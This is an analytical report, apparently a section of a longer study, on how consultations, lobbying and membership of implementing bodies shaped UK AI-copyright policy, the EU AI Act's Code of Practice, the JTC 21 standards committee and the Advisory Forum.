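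The reversal may also not last. Clementine Collett, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed 19 representatives of creative industry bodies, found that the government had not ruled out an exception for commercial data mining and that technology companies were still lobbying for one, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose* (2026). Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and by late October his government had not clearly set out a policy on the subject, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026).

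Follow-up work has also been delayed. In a letter of 13 October, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the culture committee asked which minister was now responsible and when the government would start a consultation on digital replicas (AI-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness), which it had scheduled for that summer. Ten days later the government promised to launch it by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*.

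### When a consultation has changed a plan

A consultation has plausibly changed a plan if officials put the plan on record beforehand, later departed from it in a direction respondents asked for, and referred to the replies in explaining why. Britain's decision to drop its preferred option meets all three conditions, though other pressures also helped. On transparency, British officials counted and accurately described the demand for a legal duty, but have so far not acted on it.

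Colombia's roadmap fails the second condition because nobody outside the ministry can identify a change. Australia meets the third, but its expert group is weaker evidence than the British reversal because there is no record of what officials intended before they read the submissions. Only the replies and the report are available for the American consultation on open weights, so readers can't tell whether the comments changed anything or confirmed what the agency already thought.

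The British case also complicates the complaint that governments consult too late. The government had already defined the problem, written the options and chosen a preferred one before consulting the public. Respondents could still help defeat that option because Parliament had not passed it and ministers were free to do nothing. They had less success in adding options. Several proposed narrower exceptions, for example for research, but more than a year after the consultation closed the government had only promised to consider alternatives.

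Ministers may conclude from this episode that they should not disclose their preferences. The European Commission consulted on similar questions until 3 November 2026. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the Commission stressed that its list of mechanisms was not exhaustive and did not indicate which course it preferred. Respondents may have more influence than the British ones did if the Commission really has no preference. But if it has an undisclosed preference, respondents will not know what to argue against, and researchers will struggle to tell whether the replies changed anything.

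## Lobbying records and interviews on the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Consultation replies record what people told officials in writing, but they usually leave out private meetings and why drafters changed the text between versions. Political scientists study both with process tracing, in which they follow a demand through dated meetings and drafts to a change in the text. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI suit this method because two groups decided them one after the other. Legislators reached agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and thirteen independent experts then drafted the Code of Practice, publishing three drafts before the final version. Campaign groups also saw some of the lobby papers that companies circulated between drafts.

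### How to test a chain

The dates of lobbying contacts and drafts are more useful for ruling out explanations of a change than for confirming them. Suppose a company writes to officials on 1 March asking them to delete a reporting duty, then meets them on 10 March. If the duty is first missing from a draft of 20 March, the letter or the meeting may be the reason. If it was already missing from a draft of 5 March, the meeting can't be the reason, but the letter still might be.

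Researchers therefore distinguish between two kinds of evidence. In a hoop test, they look for something that must exist if the explanation is true, such as proof that a company's demand reached the drafters before they changed the text. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing doesn't confirm it, because rival explanations may also pass. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which a drafter writes that she deleted an obligation because the company asked her to.

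The email is stronger evidence than the change in the text, as an example with invented numbers shows. A researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that lobbying did or didn't change the text. She then sees that the text moved in the direction the company wanted. Suppose this happens 90 per cent of the time when lobbying works and 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't, since companies comment on almost everything and officials have their own reasons for changing drafts. The probability that lobbying worked then rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If she instead finds the email, which would turn up in 20 per cent of cases where lobbying worked and 1 per cent of cases where it didn't, the probability rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. If she looks for the email and doesn't find it, the probability falls only to about 45 per cent, because few officials would write such a thing down.

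### Civil society and the drafting of the Act

*Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports that the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 after a consultation that included 160 civil-society respondents. Four students identified 17 possible interviewees from civil-society organisations and interviewed six, all of whom had taken part in negotiations on the Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, or both.

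The organisations had formal ways to participate but often struggled to get officials to consider their expertise. Discussions were technical and dominated by private-sector interests, and money and logistics limited how much the organisations could attend. Ki and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill doesn't fully explain these difficulties, and they partly blame institutions for offering inadequate ways to take part. Training would help organisations that can't follow the discussions, but it would do little for those that can follow them but aren't consulted.

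Ki and colleagues also concluded that organisations with little direct say could still influence policy by helping to set the agenda through advocacy and public pressure. This fits Finger's finding that agenda-setting mattered more for American teachers' unions than contact with legislators did. It is also a fair reason to doubt, as Ki and colleagues do, that Arnstein's ladder can capture everything civil society does, since a group campaigning outside the formal process isn't on any rung. But the evidence for this influence comes from people whose job is to campaign. Six interviews can't show how often campaigning worked, and Ki and colleagues interviewed only people who had taken part, so they wouldn't have heard from organisations that were never included.

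One provision of the Act shows how a researcher could check such a claim. In November 2021, more than a hundred civil-society organisations jointly called for the Act to require organisations to assess how high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. The Commission's proposal did not include this requirement. The European Parliament added it to its negotiating position in June 2023, and Article 27 of the final Act has a narrower version that covers public bodies and some private organisations, such as lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

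The demand came before the change, which partly met it, so the claim passes the hoop test. The steps between the demand and the change are harder to establish. Members of Parliament may have taken the idea from the campaigners or already wanted it. A researcher would also need to know who narrowed the duty during the negotiations with national governments, and what they would have accepted if nobody had campaigned.

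### Why so much was left to the Code

The AI Act contained very little text on general-purpose models to lobby over until late in the process. The 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no rules for models without a particular purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, which put general-purpose AI squarely on the political agenda, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory conducted with LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on policy.

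Parliament, the Commission and the member states settled the matter in a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, they severely weakened most of the binding obligations on these models and left important safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

The requirements that remained in the Act are short. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Legislators didn't settle which of these risks every developer must look for,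 what counts as an adequate test, or how much risk is acceptable.

Some of this vagueness may have been deliberate, since details fixed in 2023 would soon have been out of date. Collingridge would probably have approved of a choice that was easy to revise. But it meant that the question of which harms the law covers, which is normally settled in planning, was still partly open when implementation began.

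The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later. In the meantime, someone had to decide what those duties meant. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to use while outside bodies write technical standards, so the Code's drafters were also filling a gap that might otherwise have lasted for years.

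The experts could interpret the Act but not change it, which is why many arguments about the Code were really about how much discretion they had. Meta, Google and Microsoft objected that the drafts went beyond the Act. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the final Code fell short of the Act.

### Who met whom

The AI Office invited anyone with an interest to apply to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, according to the European Commission's own description of the procedure as of March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office also appointed the thirteen experts, who chaired or co-chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The developers that the Code would apply to also had separate workshops with the experts.

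| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | First plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with a survey for comments |
| Week of 13 January 2025 | Working groups meet |
| Week of 20 January 2025 | Provider workshops; member states' representatives meet the experts |
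| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| Week of 17 March 2025 | Working groups meet |
| Week of 24 March 2025 | Fourth provider workshops |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |

The first provider workshop took place before there was a draft, so developers could talk to the experts while the structure of the Code was still open. Others could give early views only in writing, through a separate consultation on general-purpose AI that drew more than 430 responses.

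Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by head count. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of a list of those invited to the provider workshops. That implies a little over thirty companies were on the list, or about 8 per cent of the approved organisations. But these companies could attend the provider workshops in addition to the meetings open to the other 350 or so organisations.

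Participation in that one kind of meeting was also rather limited. Participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation that took part, there was no chat function and people could react to speakers only with emojis. The European Commission said participants could comment during meetings. This is compatible with van der Geest's account if the Commission meant those who obtained a speaking slot, but people sometimes had to apply for a slot before seeing the document under discussion.

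The European Writers Council couldn't get a full list of individual participants, so its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Such a list helps small organisations because those with similar aims can find one another, divide the reading and vote for the same questions. Large companies have the resources to follow every working group themselves.

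Civil-society groups were present from the start, but their first separate discussion with the experts was a workshop held after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told participants there that only minor changes were still possible. Of the events described here, this one most clearly matches the general complaint that participation comes too late.

The two campaign groups have an interest in finding corporate privilege, and they relied partly on anonymous insiders. One insider claimed that large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil-society organisations combined, which would be difficult to check. The groups' main point about access is better supported. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, but by its own description, providers had dedicated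 workshops in addition to the plenary. It is much less clear what the providers said there. The Commission promised transparency about these discussions, but the groups' sources said other participants never received the minutes.

Reporters Without Borders eventually walked out. Other organisations considered leaving but feared that the Code would be weaker without them, even though staying might help to legitimise it.

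### How discrimination moved down the list

The dispute over which risks developers must assess is the most useful to trace. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft introduced a split between systemic risks, which developers would have to assess, and weaker "additional risks for consideration". The systemic risks included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight. The experts put most risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment in the weaker category, but kept large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk.

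Google and Microsoft each wrote a paper arguing, in identical wording, that looking for the risk of this kind of discrimination should be optional too. In the third draft, the experts moved it to "other types of risk for potential consideration". A developer would have to look for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable. Civil-society organisations wrote an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also told her of their "great concern".

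The campaign groups wrote that the companies "got their way". The companies did get the change they had asked for, but the evidence is stronger for some of the steps linking their lobbying to that change than for others.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved | Confidential papers that the campaign groups saw | Documented |
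| The companies put this to people with a say | They submitted the papers to member states | Documented |
| The request reached the thirteen experts | Governments and providers both met the experts in January | Inferred: the meetings gave them the opportunity, but what they said is not on record |
| The experts moved discrimination | The second and third drafts | Documented |
| They did so because of the request | The direction and timing of the change | Inferred |

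The third link matters because the groups describe papers sent to governments, not to the experts. A government might have repeated the request to the experts, ignored it or argued against it. The companies might also have made the request directly at a provider workshop. Minutes of these meetings, or interviews with the experts, could help show which of these happened.

The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, perhaps a trade association. It would be evidence of influence on the experts only if the same distinctive wording had also appeared in the third draft.

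The experts might have made the change for other reasons. The first is the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much simpler systems can also discriminate on a large scale, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed, so an expert could have concluded without any lobbying that discrimination often fails this condition. However, the same definition explicitly mentions harm to fundamental rights, so legislators evidently expected some risks to fundamental rights to qualify.

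Political pressure is another possible explanation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, before the third draft appeared, Virkkunen responded to criticism from Meta and Google by promising that the Code would not create "any extra burden", and the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation. The American government also sent the Commission a letter that called the Code excessively burdensome, but Corporate Europe Observatory dates the report of it to the end of April, seven weeks after the third draft. The letter could have affected the final version but probably not the decision to move discrimination.

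The experts had already put most fundamental-rights risks in the weaker category when Google and Microsoft asked them to move discrimination there too. The papers can't explain that earlier decision, because they were written in response to it. The companies may have lobbied for it earlier, or the experts may have thought that a code for the most capable models should focus on catastrophic harm. Either way, the request met less resistance than it would have if the experts had treated all rights violations as systemic.

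The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. The second draft would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft complained about having to prove their compliance, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". This second match strengthens the evidence but doesn't double it, because both changes may have the same cause. If Virkkunen's promise had led the experts to lighten the whole Code, many provisions would have moved towards the companies' requests, and researchers would find a match wherever a company had complained.

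### What the final Code requires

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, so it covers the Code only up to the third draft. The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July, with three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*).

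The safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't one of the four. But signatories also have to list other risks their model could pose, working from five types taken from the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights. The developer then decides which of the listed risks are systemic and need the full assessment.

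This is somewhat firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration", because a signatory must consider the risk. It is weaker than the second draft on discrimination, because the signatory can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic. Civil society therefore lost the item it was defending, though it may have recovered a little of it.

The case for crediting civil society with the change in July is as strong as the case for crediting Google and Microsoft with the change in March. Both times, the organisations made a demand and the experts published a new draft that moved towards what they wanted, but the evidence that the experts acted because of the demand is indirect. The companies obtained more, because they got the specific reclassification they had asked for, while the rights groups got a procedure whose results depend on the companies.

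The procedure's effect depends on how fully developers explain their reasoning. If a developer lists discrimination as a possible risk and explains in detail to the AI Office why its model doesn't create a systemic risk of it, officials at least have something to challenge. If the developer writes only one sentence, the duty will have achieved little unless the Office asks for more.

### The case for hearing developers separately

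The Act gives developers a special role. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, described the procedure to Corporate Europe Observatory as a possible compromise that gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act didn't require. However, Article 56 didn't require separate workshops either, and the AI Office was equally free to hold them for civil society from the beginning.

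There were also practical reasons for the workshops. Developers have to apply the Code, and they have technical information that its drafters may lack. Companies may also be unwilling to discuss their security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people, some of whom work for competitors.

This argument is stronger for the Code's technical measures than for its choice of which risks to make compulsory. Google's engineers probably know more than a rights group about what it takes to check where a huge dataset came from, but they have no such advantage in judging whether large-scale discrimination is serious enough to belong on the compulsory list. A rights group may know more about how discrimination affects people. Separate access would be easier to defend if the workshops dealt only with technical feasibility, but without minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

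The experts, not the companies, wrote the Code. The AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including an absence of financial interests, according to the European AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This rules out one obvious route to capture, but an independent expert could still be persuaded by whoever supplies the most detailed information, or accept a weaker text to avoid a code that nobody signs.

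The second possibility worried several participants. The Code is voluntary, so developers could threaten to stay out. Meta's chief lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. An unnamed civil-society representative told the campaign groups that the organisers wanted to give developers just enough to get them to sign. This is one participant's view of the organisers' motives, though the organisers did have an incentive to make concessions.

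The Commission could also threaten developers with common rules, which Article 56 allowed it to impose if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Developers that don't sign the Code must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. A developer that expected stricter rules from the Commission had a reason to accept the Code. But Virkkunen's promises made such rules less likely, which would have weakened the threat.

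In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, repeating its complaint that the Code went beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft signed. Meta's refusal is good evidence that industry didn't get everything it wanted, but it doesn't show that lobbying failed. A company can win several changes between drafts and still dislike the final text, or refuse to sign because it expects to get better terms elsewhere. Google's and Microsoft's signatures are just as ambiguous, since both companies might have signed the second draft if the experts had refused to change it.

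### Two complaints to the Ombudsman

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. The Commission had given a support contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

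Insiders told the groups that the consultants mostly managed participants, handled communications and prepared meetings. The consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. If an expert reads a ten-page summary of comments from 300 organisations, whoever wrote it influences which objections the expert sees. But none of the evidence shows that the consultants left anything out or favoured their clients.

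Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said business ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the ties here could be politically problematic even if they were legal, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the Commission hadn't replied by the time the groups published.

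On 4 June 2025, the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reported their argument that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) also covered the complaint. The Ombudsman had already warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market they advised on.

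The complaint doesn't appear to have led to a major inquiry. In May 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, named three ongoing inquiries related to AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the consultants. She may have rejected the complaint, already closed it or dealt with it another way. The conflict of interest should therefore count as an allegation, supported by documented business ties but not by any known effect on the Code. One of the three inquiries concerned technical standards for AI. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency on these standards that November.

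Another of the three inquiries did concern the Code, but came from a different complaint. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the Code excused developers from the Act's duty to keep information on their models' energy use, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025). The Commission had told him that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate and couldn't amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

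If the Commission is right about its powers, drafting was the last good opportunity to change individual provisions. Someone who objected to one exemption afterwards would have to persuade the Commission to reject the entire Code, including the parts that nearly everyone supported. A few extra meetings with the experts during drafting would then matter far more than any number of comments after July 2025.

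Anjinho opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual elements. She closed it on 8 October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, so Lagodinsky got a public answer to his objection but no guarantee that the text would change.

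## Who sits on the bodies that carry out the EU AI Act

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. A committee called JTC 21 is writing technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An Advisory Forum advises the European Commission on applying the Act as a whole. Researchers can count how many members of the committee and the forum come from companies and how many from civil society, but these counts don't show who writes the text, who votes on it or who can afford to attend.

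### How a standard gains legal force

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an acceptable level and to use representative data, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. Legislators left such details to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

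In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission described how standards gain legal effect under the Act. The Commission requests standards, JTC 21 drafts them, and the Commission checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. If they do, it publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal, which makes them harmonised standards with legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company may use another method but has to show that it is good enough.

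A standard might require makers of recruitment software to compare error rates for men and women, but not for older and younger applicants. A company that made only the required comparison would be presumed to comply with the law, even if its software unfairly rejected older people. The people who chose the comparisons would therefore have decided much of what the law means for older applicants.

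Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) reports that large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert on the committee said the international definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote its own, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

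### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and they tell participants in their code of conduct not to reveal who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It counted people who described themselves as members or whom others clearly described as involved, found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages, and sorted them all by employer.

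| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The first two rows give the often-quoted figure of 55 per cent. The campaign group acknowledged that it couldn't confirm every membership, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That assumption is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21.

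The LinkedIn search alone can't establish that business had a majority, because it didn't identify every member. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them. The share from companies and consultancies could then be as low as 39 per cent, if none of the 57 belonged to either group, or as high as 68 per cent, if all of them did. But the Commission accepted in the same response that industry still supplied most participants, and defended this by arguing that standards are highly technical.

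A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, citing a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025. In it, civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results may differ because the committee's membership had changed, or because people who cared about inclusiveness were more likely to answer. The two counts may also have classified consultants differently. In Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 62 per cent of the people didn't work directly for a corporation. If self-employed consultants called themselves independent in the questionnaire, much the same group of people could produce both results.

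Outsiders can't check this because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login. Even the membership list on that platform records only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Knowing a consultant's employer would still not show whose interests the consultant is paid to represent, and consultants don't have to declare this publicly.

### Who writes, who votes and who pays

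Some members also have more influence than others. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a count of 143 people is a poor guide to who decided the wording.

National delegations cast the votes, and they take their positions from committees at home. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part, two of the 89 members of the national AI committee came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert recalled that people from seven countries seemed to agree on an issue, but they all had the same line manager. The account is anonymous, but the rules allow this, and a count at European level wouldn't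 reveal it.

EU law guarantees four organisations a place in standard-setting to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. They are known as Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets the criteria for them. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for people who run technical committees, explains their rights. The organisations can send experts to working groups, comment on drafts and attach a formal opinion that voters see during the ballot. They have no vote, and a negative opinion doesn't affect the result.

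In its slides for the same presentation, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers in this system, called the opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it rarely used it. To influence the vote, ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies, which it doesn't have. It had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its work on standards, including those for wind turbines and hairdressers' gloves. It described the business model as "pay to play". Unlike companies, unions can't recover their costs by selling products that meet the standard.

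The EU partly funds civil-society participation in standards work. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million and the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS seems mostly to monitor the AI work without joining technical discussions, a difference that a membership count would not show.

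Some outsiders have power out of proportion to their numbers. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects for the Act. It represents small firms, however, so not everyone would count it as civil society. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. People from SaferAI, a nonprofit, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of their national delegations, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Joining a national delegation is harder than becoming an observer, but it gives access to the bodies that vote.

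### Drafting by smaller groups

In October 2025, the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work assigned a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The full working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias (*Speed vs Safety*, a 2025 note by the law firm CMS), the subjects on which rights groups have most to say.

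The boards also shortened the later stages. A draft standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through their national body, and then a formal vote. Under the new measures, JTC 21 could skip the formal vote if national bodies approved the draft at the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC said comments from the enquiry would then be addressed in the next version of the standard. If a member of the public who first saw the draft at the enquiry correctly identified a flaw, the standard could therefore still take effect unchanged. The Annex III organisations would also lose their second chance to submit an opinion.

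MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus procedure, arguing that handing drafts to "handpicked" experts broke the organisations' own rules. Civil society's position is less clear. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations but did not report their advice. ETUC's November newsletter mentioned concerns among "some experts" and the committee chair's plan to take them into account, but it didn't identify the experts or present an ETUC position. The documented protest thus came from people inside the drafting process, some of whom may work for companies.

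CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. However, CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication after a successful enquiry the normal route for its standards generally, and keeps the formal vote for drafts that undergo technical changes after the enquiry. The public will need to get involved earlier to have the same effect, which favours those who can follow a committee for years.

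The European Ombudsman has taken up the secrecy of this work after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The campaign group wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which include publishing minutes and members' affiliations. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a reasonable argument against banning members with conflicts of interest, but it does not justify withholding their names. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, particularly about transparency. She asked for her staff to meet Commission officials before 16 June, partly to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards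 bodies to be more open.

### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act creates a broader body, the Advisory Forum, to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the forum's members must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and that it must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, and the Commission must consult it when preparing requests for standards.

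Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025, and for months nothing visible happened. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office to ask for a timetable. Their letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), welcomed the Office's occasional consultations but argued that these did not replace the Forum. Without it, discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the Board, and outsiders needed contacts in Brussels to contribute. The signatories added that groups with uncertain funding need dates in advance so they can pay for staff.

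The Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June, 33 days later, and its first meeting was set for 19 June, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026). The letter may have sped up the announcement, but officials had more than 700 applications to assess, so they had probably done most of the selection before it arrived.

The Forum has 174 appointed members, who serve for two years, and five permanent ones: FRA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or 21 per cent. ECNL, which has a seat itself, treated these as the groups working for rights and the public interest. Industry associations can also register as non-profits, so legal form is only a rough guide to which groups do that work. The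 figure also does not show that the Commission broke the rule on balance, because academics count as non-commercial too.

By early July, the Forum had not chosen its co-chairs or adopted rules of procedure, and in late August the European Commission still described a vote on the rules as upcoming. These rules could matter more than the 21 per cent. If the Forum adopts each opinion by simple majority, a fifth of the members can easily be outvoted, though they could still put their disagreement on record if the Forum has to publish minority views.

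The Forum started too late to perform its clearest legal role, advising the Commission, on the first request for AI standards, which the Commission made in 2023 and amended in 2025. By the time the Forum existed, JTC 21 had been working on the high-risk standards for years, and the Forum could advise only on later requests or on problems with the drafts.

### Who was heard before the Digital Omnibus

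The Forum also came too late for most of the debate on changing the Act. The Commission's call for evidence on how to simplify EU rules on data, cybersecurity and AI closed on 14 October 2025. On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Among other changes, the package would delay the high-risk requirements for companies until standards and other support were ready.

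Anyone could answer the call, including civil society groups, but respondents were asked how to simplify the rules, not whether companies needed more time. Five weeks also left little time to reconsider a package covering three areas of law. After November, Parliament and the member states could still change the proposal, and outsiders could lobby both. The signatories of the April letter argued that the Forum would have been useful for advice on the changes to the Act and its schedule. Civil society could still be consulted without the Forum, but its absence removed the one setting in which companies and rights groups would have had to answer each other's arguments.

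The amendment entered into force in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, most of which were due that August, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The slow work of JTC 21, a closed committee, had helped to make the case for this delay, which postponed legal duties for everyone. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of stalling on purpose because they preferred international standards. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, and slides on the standards work published by the Council of the EU mentioned the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting. Wider participation probably slowed the standards work further, and the slow progress then became a reason to give the drafting to fewer people.

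### When outsiders can change how a law is applied

Civil society has had more success with the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. In February 2024, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Global Witness, Bits of Freedom and Germany's Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complained to the Commission that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. Group membership can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexual orientation, and the Act bars platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people with such data. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information in March. In June, LinkedIn switched the feature off in the EU, without accepting that it had broken the law.

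The LinkedIn complaint is better evidence of influence than most of the changes to the Code of Practice. It named a specific feature, the Commission linked its questions to the complaint, and LinkedIn removed the feature within four months. The Commission might eventually have found the problem itself, and LinkedIn may have removed the feature because it earned little. One success also doesn't show how often complaints work, but it does show that organisations can sometimes still have influence during implementation. Two of the four organisations, EDRi and Bits of Freedom, also signed the letter about the Advisory Forum, so skill alone doesn't explain the different outcomes.

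The groups could invoke a clear prohibition, so they were asking officials to apply a decision that legislators had already made. A rights group in JTC 21 has to persuade a committee to decide how much bias is acceptable. The Digital Services Act also gives users, and organisations acting for them, a right to complain to national authorities, which must assess the complaints. This makes complainants harder to ignore than advisers.

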